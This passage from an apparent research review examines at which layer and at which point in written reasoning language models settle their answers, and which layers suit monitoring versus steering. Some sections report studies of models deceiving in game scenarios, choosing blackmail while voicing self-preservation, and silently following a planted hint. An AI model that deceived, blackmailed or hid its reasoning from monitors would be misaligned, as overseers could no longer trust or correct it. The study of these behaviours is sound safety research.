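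These two explanations fit Hu's study better than that of Csordás and colleagues. MQuAKE varies the number of hops, which is a fairly controlled measure of difficulty, but the depth score stayed flat. The most likely explanation is that the score leaves out work that affects only the current token, though the sample was also small, at 20 questions per number of hops. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Curth and colleagues found the shift mainly in their larger models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, but Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 70 billion. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compute the depth score and apply the lens on the same single-token questions.

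Testing with single-token answers isn't enough by itself to reveal a shift. The Hard Decision Layer that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured barely moved between everyday and graduate-level questions, but it probably marks where the model attaches a letter to its choice, which every multiple-choice question requires. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives another reason to separate difficulty from other influences. Raising the playing strength that a chess model was asked to imitate moved the work of its attention heads 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, but harder puzzles didn't produce an orderly shift.

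### Recall compared with reasoning

Tasks differ in type as well as difficulty. A common claim is that models recall facts in early layers and reason in later ones. *Exploring Concept Depth* is an early paper that makes this claim.

*Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) found that probes trained on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models could read simpler properties from shallow layers but usually needed deeper layers for more complex ones. But a probe's success at a layer doesn't show that the model uses the information there.

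Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, compared recall and reasoning directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 30 prompts for each. According to their text, layers 0 to 6 mainly support recall and layers 17 to 27 mainly support reasoning. Their table of consistently specialised layers doesn't match this, since it lists layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning and 15 layers for recall, including 17, 19 and 25.

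They also disabled the parts of the model that they had linked to each task. Disabling the recall parts reduced recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%, while disabling the reasoning parts reduced recall accuracy by 3% and reasoning accuracy by 14%. This is some evidence that the two tasks depend on different components, but not that those components lie at different depths. With 30 prompts per task, a 15-point drop is only four or five answers. Some of the reasoning prompts also may not require reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. A model could answer this from memory.

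A larger set of experiments shows that the scoring method can make tasks appear to differ. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and measured the loss of accuracy on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answers to the same questions, removing middle or deep layers also reduced accuracy substantially.

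This weakens Song and colleagues' comparison between tasks. On HellaSwag, which they scored by comparing probabilities, the middle and late layers of Llama hardly mattered. On GSM8K, where the models wrote out solutions, removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 and 35, reduced accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. They conclude that reasoning depends more on deep layers. But small errors also have many chances to do harm in a written solution. If each token still has a 99.5% chance of being acceptable after a layer is removed, independently of the others, a 200-token solution has only a 37% chance of containing no error.

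The same problem affects early exit. Measurements of Qwen3-8B in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) suggested that MMLU offered less opportunity to stop early than other tasks. In practice, however, early exit helped more on MMLU than on GSM8K, because GSM8K has stricter criteria for a correct answer.

In mental arithmetic, the model has to give the result immediately, without writing out a solution. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found that they could delay the calculation until late in the model and confine it to the last token without losing much accuracy. The last token needed to receive information from the other tokens in only a few middle layers. Simple facts also reach the answer position after the midpoint of many models, so this result doesn't place arithmetic clearly deeper than recall. The differences Gao reported between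 categories of fact don't establish that depth varies with the task either, because they may mostly reflect which answers the model knew.

### Longer contexts in reFlow

A reader asked reuAC whether the boundary in *reFlow* differs between factual recall and multi-step reasoning. In reply, reuAC compared short, direct contexts with longer ones containing complex clauses, and looked for the layer after which an intervention no longer overrode the model's own prediction. This "point of no return" was typically around layer 18 for short contexts and as late as layer 28 for some complex ones. In the 36-layer version, these layers are at 50% and 78% of the depth.

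The test varied sentence length and syntax but didn't compare recall with reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the boundary moves between those two kinds of task. Sentence length doesn't separate them, since a short sentence can require two lookups and a long one only simple recall.

reuAC's explanation is that complex contexts force the model to keep its internal states "fluid" for longer while it combines distant information. Another possibility is that the model was less sure of its predictions in those contexts. Suppose a fixed push reduces the lead of the model's answer by 8 at layer 0, and by 0.25 less at each later layer. The reduction is then 3.5 at layer 18 and 1 at layer 28. If the answer's lead is just under 3.5 on one prompt and just under 1 on another, the push can change the first answer up to layer 18 and the second up to layer 28. The boundary differs by ten layers even though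 the push reduces the lead by the same amounts on both prompts.

The forum reply doesn't give the leads, the strength of the push or the number of prompts. A fair comparison would match the short and long contexts by the size of the lead. Without that comparison, the result shows that this kind of edit can work at later layers for some prompts, but not why.

### Rhymes and facts in two small models

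Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, compares rhyming with factual recall. Prolepsis is Jacopin's term for when a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry it forward and no later layer corrects it. The study looked for this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. The direct comparison of the two tasks comes from Llama.

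To test recall, Jacopin took 89 pairs of facts and replaced the vectors at one fact's subject tokens with those from the other fact, in blocks of four layers. The prediction changed in 22.5% of attempts at layers 0 to 3, 17.6% at layers 8 to 11 and none of 596 attempts at layers 12 to 15. Jacopin therefore calls the factual decision irrevocable by layer 12.

This is the last layer where intervening at the source position is effective, so it doesn't show that the answer can no longer be changed at other positions. In another of Jacopin's tests, adding the difference between the vectors for France and Germany changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, regardless of the layer where it was added.

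Pushes smaller than about 1.2 times the difference between the two facts' vectors had little effect on recall. The next one or two layers removed 81% of such a push in Llama and 92% in Gemma. A push below this size could fail at every layer and make the answer look fixed from the start. Jacopin found no such threshold for rhymes, where the effect on the attention heads grew roughly in proportion to the push before levelling off.

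Jacopin identified the heads whose attention changed most during the edits. In Llama, their average depth was 46% of the way through the model for rhymes and 80% for recall. None of the five heads that recurred across rhyme prompts was among the top ten for recall.

The rhyme figure comes from only four prompts and leaves out heads that were important for just one of them. Each prompt had a different leading head, at layers 6, 9, 14 and 15. Their average is layer 11, or 69% of the depth, much closer to the figure for recall. One of these four heads was also the leading head for recall. The evidence for a gap of 34 percentage points in depth between the two tasks is therefore weak, though they may well use different heads.

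In July 2026, Jacopin corrected the paper's claim to have located where the model plans a rhyme in advance. The edits take effect at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model writes the next word, and edits at the preceding line break do nothing in these models. What the rhyme experiment measures is therefore closer to choosing a rhyming word than to planning a line. Jacopin also reduced the claim that commitment needs more than 16 layers to a hypothesis, because it rests on two models that differ in much more than depth.

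Late edits could still change the rhyme. In Gemma, adding a feature for the word "black" at layer 25, the last layer, gave that word a probability of 52.2%. But Jacopin separately reports that adding contradictory features at layers 23 to 25 did not change an answer, even at twice the strength of the original edit. Whether a rhyme looks fixed at those layers therefore depends on which feature is added and how strongly.

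### The reported shifts side by side

The rows below use different measures, so their layer numbers and percentages aren't directly comparable with each other.

| Study | Task contrast | Measure | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | MATH difficulty levels; MQuAKE hops | Influence of each layer on later tokens | None found |
| Hu and colleagues | HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24 | Cosine measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Layers 17, 20, 18 |
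| Hu and colleagues | HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24 | Lens measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Layer 25 on all three |
| Cui and Luo | Research compared with coding and spreadsheets | Cosine measure | Almost none in Qwen3; 28% to 74% in GLM-4.5-Air |
| Curth and colleagues | Stories with 2 to 10 steps | Logit lens at the answer position | Several layers later for long stories in some larger models |
| Curth and colleagues | Stories with 2 to 10 steps | Patching the changed relation word | Generally stops working earlier in long stories |
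| Curth and colleagues | The same stories, after training all weights | Logit lens at the answer position | Clearly later for long stories |
| Kaplan | Kinds of text | Share of tokens produced at half depth | From 8% (Chinese explanations) to 96% (arithmetic) |
| Song and colleagues | HellaSwag compared with GSM8K | Accuracy after removing a layer | Deep layers matter more on GSM8K, but the scoring differs |
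| Fartale and colleagues | Recall compared with reasoning | Specialised layers | Unclear, because text and table disagree |
| *reFlow* | Short compared with complex contexts | Last layer at which an intervention works | From about layer 18 to as late as 28 |
| Jacopin | Rhyming compared with recall | Average depth of the main attention heads | 46% for rhymes, 80% for recall |

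## When a model reasons in writing, at what point is the answer fixed?

A model that writes out its reasoning makes a full forward pass for every token, so it may run through all its layers thousands of times before it answers. The answer is therefore fixed at some point in the text as well as at some layer. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might write "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin. Let me check that. Yes, the answer is Austin." The answer may be settled after the second sentence, but the model still runs every layer for each remaining token, and each of those tokens is fixed at its own layer.

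When the model writes the last "Austin", it can copy the word from earlier in the text. Patching that forward pass would show the layer where the model copies the answer, not the layer where it found it.

Hu and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length don't use more layers per token, so they do their extra work by running more passes. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In those cases, more of the decision happens within a single pass.

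### Interrupting the model after each sentence

Researchers can test when an answer is settled by stopping the model partway through its reasoning and making it answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence for three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Each time, they cut the text, closed the reasoning section, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the resulting answer and its probability.

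If $p_i$ is the probability of the model's top answer after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence that raises it most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left[\, p_i - p_{i-1} \,\right]$$

An invented example with six sentences shows how this works:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | 12 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
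| 3 | 18 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.95 | +0.40 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The boundary is sentence 4, where the final answer, 24, becomes the most likely answer. But the formula doesn't depend on which answer the probability belongs to. If 18 had reached 0.70 after sentence 2, its jump of 0.45 would have been the largest, and the boundary would have fallen on an answer the model later dropped. This seems to be rare, because almost all the forced answers after the boundary matched the final one.

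As with the Hard Decision Layer, every text has such a boundary by definition, so it matters how much larger the largest jump is than the others. In gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Both models therefore wrote a lot of text after their answers had stabilised, often including phrases that express doubt or announce a check.

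Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 and forced the model to answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same change after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

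The comparison makes errors in the later text look less harmful, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary when only the later numbers were wrong. When the earlier numbers were wrong, it had no intact copy, since the researchers had removed everything after the boundary. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs. The later text can therefore mislead the model, though it may add nothing in an ordinary run.

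Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained small probes on the model's internal states. A probe uses one layer's vectors at the ends of recent sentences to predict whether the model has no clear answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. On the competition problems, stopping when the probe detected a final answer saved a median of 35% of the reasoning tokens in gpt-oss-20b, 48% in Qwen3-14B and 55% in Gemma.

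The 55% figure comes from the least reliable of the three probes, which fired before the boundary in 16% of Gemma's texts and never fired in 25%. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. In gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the first sign of a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's accuracy, while waiting for five such signs in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

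### Easy and hard questions

According to Scalena and colleagues, the boundary's position depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. But Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that difficulty had a large effect. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. Their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond started near chance and improved as the models wrote.

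The two groups chose their questions differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Scalena's group dropped every text where the model could answer correctly without any written reasoning. Answers to those questions settle earliest, and MMLU probably contains many of them because it mostly tests recall. Among the questions that remain, difficulty may matter less. *First Try Matters* (2025) suggests that difficulty matters even within mathematics, since models took longer to write a first candidate answer on AIME contest problems than on an easier set.

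Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. In the smallest model that Boppana and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full DeepSeek-R1, the probe was accurate almost immediately.

Probes that combined vectors from many tokens, trained separately for each layer, could decode the final answer in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. Ordinary linear probes that read a single token's vector failed at every layer. So an answer can be settled without being readable at the token the model is currently writing.

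### Commitment before the answer is stated

A forced answer interrupts the model, and the added phrase may push it to choose sooner than it otherwise would. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoided cutting the text. At each token, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with fixed phrases that give the answer "yes" or "no":

$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no})$$

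A positive $\delta_t$ favours "yes". The commitment time is the first token at which $\delta_t$ favours the model's eventual answer by at least 2 and after which it doesn't change sign before the model states that answer. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88%, counting only the two answers. The commitment time is much like a readout depth, but measured along the text instead of the layers.

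A simpler test, restarting the model from an intermediate token and checking whether it reaches the same answer, would be meaningless if the model always picks the most likely token. The model would write exactly the same text again, so it would appear committed from the first token.

In the main task, Qwen3-4B had to work out whether the sum of four numbers is even. It filled in a five-line template that ends with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". On average, the model committed to its answer 17 tokens before the verdict, which came at about token 43. With other wordings and a second task, the average gap ranged from 17 to 31 tokens.

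The template makes this lead less surprising. Its third line gives the total and its fourth labels the total even or odd, so the model has written everything it needs before the verdict. The median lead in the main task was only 10 tokens, roughly the length of the fourth line plus the start of the fifth, so the model probably fixed its answer at about the time it finished the sum in a typical case.

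The second task is better evidence of early commitment. The model had to judge whether one sum is larger than another, and it committed 31 tokens before its verdict, which came at about token 37, so it must often have favoured an answer before writing most of the calculation. It was wrong in 16% of cases, and in eight of those cases it had committed to the wrong answer in advance. Zhang and colleagues stress that the measure tracks what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

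This analysis can identify the moment of commitment only afterwards. In the main task, the model's preference switched between answers about four times per text before it settled, so a strong preference at one token doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it.

Linear probes recovered $\delta_t$ best from layers 20 to 23 of 36. Steering at layer 24 moved $\delta_t$ in the intended direction in 68% of cases, but the average shift was only 0.115, while the typical distance of $\delta_t$ from zero was about 2.58. None of the answers the model then generated changed, but the shift was far too small to show whether they were fixed.

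### Steps and layers in the same experiment

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to every second layer of nine open models after each reasoning step and recorded the probability of the correct answer's token. They counted a model as committed when this probability exceeded 0.3, then checked whether the text had already stated the answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches, the probability was barely changing while the model continued to write.

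The researchers report that the answer never changed during such steps in the 314 texts they examined. This is nearly true by definition, because a step counts as one of these only if the probability changes by less than 0.02. Replacing the text of these steps is a better test, and it left accuracy essentially unchanged. Cutting the reasoning at one of these steps also gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

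Their measure can also be late, detecting an answer only once the model states it and missing the derivation before it. In one problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote an inequality showing that a certain expression is at least 16, and the lens still gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 one step later, when the model wrote that the minimum is 16.

Within each forward pass, the answer's probability was close to chance in early layers and often rose sharply near the last ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the increase usually came in the final 13% of the layers. The logit lens often decodes an answer at a later layer than the one where the model computes it, so this rise is weak evidence that the model fixes its answer late.

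Li and colleagues therefore also edited the vectors. They took the direction $\hat{d}$ that the scoring matrix assigns to the answer's token and subtracted it at the last position:

$$h_l' = h_l - \alpha\,(h_l \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

They then let the model continue and counted how often its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows the share of answers that changed for four combinations of model and task. The "R1" models are Qwen2.5 models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and ProsQA is a set of planning puzzles with invented words.

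| Model and task | Questions | 50% depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 60 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| R1 7B, ProsQA | 60 | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| R1 32B, ProsQA | 20 | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| R1 32B, MATH-500 | 20 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Changes were most common late in the network in two of these combinations and halfway through in the other two. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, the most sensitive layer was at 86% of the depth on the planning puzzles and 50% on mathematics. This is only weak evidence that the boundary depends on the task, because with 20 questions, 55% is just 11 answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the edit hardly affected any model at any of the four depths.

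The edit also did more than remove the answer's direction. An $\alpha$ of 1 does that, but the researchers tried values up to 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. An $\alpha$ of 5 leaves a component four times the size of the original, pointing the opposite way. In one puzzle this made the model keep repeating fragments of the answer, which counts as a wrong answer but doesn't show that the model had been about to choose differently.

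### When deceptive answers become likely

Resampling shows where a model's reasoning is likely to lead, rather than what the model would say if forced to answer immediately. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used resampling to study deception in four reasoning models. They kept the text up to a chosen sentence, had the model continue it 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended deceptively.

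The study uses five purpose-built situations in which deception is advantageous but nobody asks for it. In one, a player lays cards face down and announces their rank, and in another, a car seller knows about hidden defects. The rules of each situation determine what counts as deceptive, so the labels need no human judgement, but they don't measure intent. In a maze game, for example, any advice that doesn't follow a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

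The researchers call a sentence a commitment juncture if it raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, 16 to 58% of the deceptive texts contained one, and the first came on average 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In three of the four models, most deceptive texts had no commitment juncture. In those texts, deception may have become likely gradually or in several smaller steps.

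The study used only starting situations where the model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't, so it excludes cases where the outcome was certain from the start. Despite the paper's title, the model can still go either way after a juncture. For example, a sentence that raises the share of deceptive continuations from 20% to 55% counts as a juncture, although 45% of the continuations are still honest.

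Some of the change is detectable inside the model. Merrill and Srivastava trained predictors on four situations and tested them on the fifth. Given one sentence with a juncture and one without, predictors based on attention and internal states picked the one with the juncture 70 to 76% of the time, while predictors based on the words did so at most 54% of the time. In one model, they also steered a set of attention heads just before a juncture, which reduced deception from 63% to 52%. They steered only the next 50 tokens, and the model could still turn to deception afterwards.

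### Can later text reverse a settled answer?

Without intervention, models rarely change their first answer. *First Try Matters* found that most of the reflection after a first candidate answer confirms it. But some reconsideration is real. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost only in responses where their probes also showed a large shift in the predicted answer, although the two didn't reliably occur at the same point in the text.

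A request to check can reverse many more answers. Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished reasoning and let the models continue, using 40 questions per task. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on another logic task fell from 87.5% to 65%. So an answer the model would otherwise have kept can still change when someone adds a sentence.

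The effect of adding a sentence to a model's reasoning depends heavily on where the sentence comes from. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning as it considered blackmailing someone. Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. An edit to the text can therefore fail even when the outcome isn't yet fixed, just as steering can fail when the direction is poorly chosen.

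Deleting a sentence can also fail to show whether the answer depends on it, because the model may write the same thing again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that when a model rewrites a calculation or an expression of uncertainty, it usually produces another sentence of the same kind. If the answer stays the same after a calculation is deleted, the model may have redone the calculation.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision to blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Part of that difference could come from selection, since a text in which no blackmail plan reappears is likely to be one in which the model chose something else anyway.

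Another of their experiments found no sharp boundary. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and chose 40 texts in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each text into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices in the text, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

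## Should monitoring and intervention use different layers?

In the forum thread about *reFlow*, the reader who asked about tasks was building a monitor for a project called Prooftrail. The monitor compares a model's internal states at layer 27 over time and treats a cosine similarity above 0.95 as a sign that the model is looping. The reader chose layer 27 because the signal was clearest there. Since reuAC's steering had no effect beyond layer 18, the reader concluded that corrections would have to be made at an earlier layer than the monitoring. The reader later called this "monitor deep, intervene early", and reuAC agreed.

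After reuAC reported boundaries as late as layer 28 for complex contexts, the reader suggested that the same layer might work for both monitoring and intervention on complex tasks. The reader's own task, repairing five interdependent bugs in a program, seemed complex enough.

However, layer 28 of the 36-layer reFlow model is 78% of the way through, equivalent to about layer 25 in the reader's 32-layer Qwen model, so layer 27 would already be past that point. Even if Qwen's boundary were at layer 28, layer 27 would be a poor place to intervene, because an edit's effect isn't strongest at the last layer where it still works.

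### What each job needs

A monitor needs a layer where the relevant information is readable, while an intervention needs later computation that will use the change. A monitor can read the final prediction from the last layer's output, but changing that output can only affect the scores for the next token. An intervention after the first layer can affect almost the whole model, but the state it is meant to change may not exist yet.

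The right depth for a monitor also depends on what it is meant to detect. A monitor may be able to detect that a prompt asks about weapons as soon as the model has processed the request, but it can detect that the model will answer "Paris" only once the model has worked out the answer. The right depth for an intervention likewise depends on what it is meant to change. Agarwal's edits to the input word failed in late layers, while pushes towards a specific answer at the last token worked best there.

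### The 26-fold gap

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared monitoring and intervention in three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, they trained probes to recognise emotions and steered the model towards an emotion. Each push was up to 12% of the norm of the vector being steered, so it didn't get relatively weaker with depth. A separate classifier then scored the emotion in the model's text.

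| Model | Layers | Best probing layer | Best steering layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (100%) | 20 (74%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) |

The percentages run from 0% at layer 0 to 100% at the last layer. In MiniCPM, the order is the reverse of "monitor deep, intervene early".

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer stays in a narrow band while the best probing layer can be almost anywhere. But three layers chosen at random would fall within 26 percentage points of each other in depth about one time in six. MiniCPM's best steering layer may also have ranked first by chance, because steering four of the model's layers at once raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.122.

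They also report that, across 30 prompts, steering in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer. The table shows the underlying results.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
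| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The ratio of 26 compares pushing at four layers with pushing at layer 27 alone. Pushing at layer 18 alone has about seven times the effect of pushing at layer 27, a figure that Wang and colleagues also give. Pushing at four layers has 3.6 times the effect of pushing at layer 18 alone, close to the factor of four expected if equal effects added up. The 26-fold gap is the product of these two ratios.

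Even the sevenfold difference is very uncertain, because its denominator, the estimated effect at layer 27, is close to zero. If the true effect there were 0.05, which is well within the interval, the ratio would be about 3. The interval for layer 18 also includes zero, so these 30 prompts don't clearly show that steering at that layer works. A fairer test of position would compare the four middle layers with four late ones, such as 24 to 27.

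Wang and colleagues' full sweep of single layers is better evidence. They steered each of the 28 layers towards three emotions at two strengths, with 20 prompts and five random seeds, producing 16,800 texts. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040), and was close to zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27.

These peaks slightly overstate the effect because each is the highest of 28 values, but the overall shape supports steering joy in the middle-to-late layers. The effect for sadness is so small that its best layer means little, and a weaker push produced a second peak at layer 5. With the emotions combined, the best layer moved from 18 to 20 as the push increased from 8% to 12% of the norm.

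To explain the pattern, they propose that steering works where the concept is already readable and enough layers remain to act on it:

$$\text{effect}(l) \propto \max(0,\ a_l - \theta) \times \max(0,\ l_{\text{last}} - l - \tau)$$

Here $a_l$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $l$, $\theta$ is the minimum useful accuracy and $\tau$ is the minimum number of remaining layers. Each model has its own fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$. With these values, the formula gave the right steering layer for Qwen but was off by one layer for Phi-4 and nine for MiniCPM.

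The two successes are weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers had to match only one peak per model. The formula fails on MiniCPM because it can never place the best steering layer deeper than the best probing layer. Past the best probing layer, the first factor is never larger than it was there, and the second keeps shrinking. Either MiniCPM's measured steering peak is noise or the formula is wrong.

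### Probing accuracy is nearly flat

The best probing layer matters less than these gaps suggest. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering, so moving the monitor there from layer 27 would reduce its accuracy by at most 5%. Wang and colleagues chose layer 27 by training probes on audio or images and testing them on text, so a monitor trained on text might have a different best layer.

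*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Its probes detected whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, and whether the model was unlikely to answer a question correctly. The paper measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

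For each model and concept, the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. In Llama, layer 28 was best at detecting questions the model couldn't answer, with an AUROC of 0.921, but layer 14 scored 0.915 and the intervals overlapped. The curve is so flat that the location of its peak is close to arbitrary.

Steering was much more sensitive to depth. The table shows Llama's results for truthfulness and sentiment, with a push of 10% of the norm at every layer. The truthfulness column shows the change in the true answer's lead over the best false one, and the sentiment column shows the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words, so their units differ.

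| Layer of 32 | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.979 | 0.457 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

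At layer 28, a monitor can still detect truthfulness well, but steering has almost no effect on truthfulness. Sentiment steering, however, is strongest at this layer. One likely reason for this difference is that late steering can directly raise the scores of positive words, while true answers share no common vocabulary to promote.

Truthfulness steering peaked at 31% of the depth in Llama and 44% in the other two models, below the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. In Qwen3.5-9B, sentiment steering kept getting stronger up to the deepest layer tested, at 88% of the depth. So the best steering depth varies with the task and the model, and no single band covers these results.

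In Llama, a truthfulness push of the same relative size changed the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral sentences about 15 times as much at layer 28 as at layer 4. The late push was therefore strong enough to affect the output, and it failed for some other reason.

### Reading and steering can need different directions

A good monitoring direction can be a poor steering direction even at the same layer. The usual steering direction is the difference between the average states for the two classes, $\Delta\mu$. A good probe also takes into account how much the states vary within each class, which the matrix $\Sigma$ describes. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the two:

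$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that allows for this variation, and a very large one gives the plain difference of averages.

For example, suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With $\lambda = 0$, the probe's direction is proportional to (1/9, 1). It gives little weight to the first axis because that axis is noisier, which helps it separate the classes. But if the model uses both axes, a push in this direction barely changes the first one, and only 78% of the push's length lies along the difference between the averages.

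In the experiments, the best probing direction for truthfulness had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$ at the same level of side effects. The best probing direction for sentiment steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probing direction was. A researcher who steers with a probe's direction and sees little effect may therefore wrongly attribute the result to the choice of layer.

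A concept's direction also changes with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through each of 29 models and divided each model into regions around the layers where a concept's two classes were furthest apart. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a region was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73°. A direction from the monitoring layer is therefore unlikely to work unchanged at a distant steering layer.

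Henry's results don't show that the layer where a concept's direction stops turning is a better place to remove it than other layers at a similar depth. Henry removed the direction at different layers and measured how well the last layer still separated the two classes. Removing it just after the region where it turns worked better than removing it at the region's peak in 69.2% of combinations. Compared with other layers at a similar depth, it worked better in 53.3%, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.456).

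The advantage of removing the direction later therefore seems to come from the layer's depth rather than from the direction having settled. Later removal also leaves fewer layers to rebuild the separation before it is measured. The test measures separation inside the model, not the text it writes, so it gives little reason to choose a monitoring or steering layer by where the direction settles.

### The gap can depend on training

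Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied diffusion language models, which start from masked or corrupted text and refine all positions over many steps. Two of the models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same 12-layer design and training data but different training objectives.

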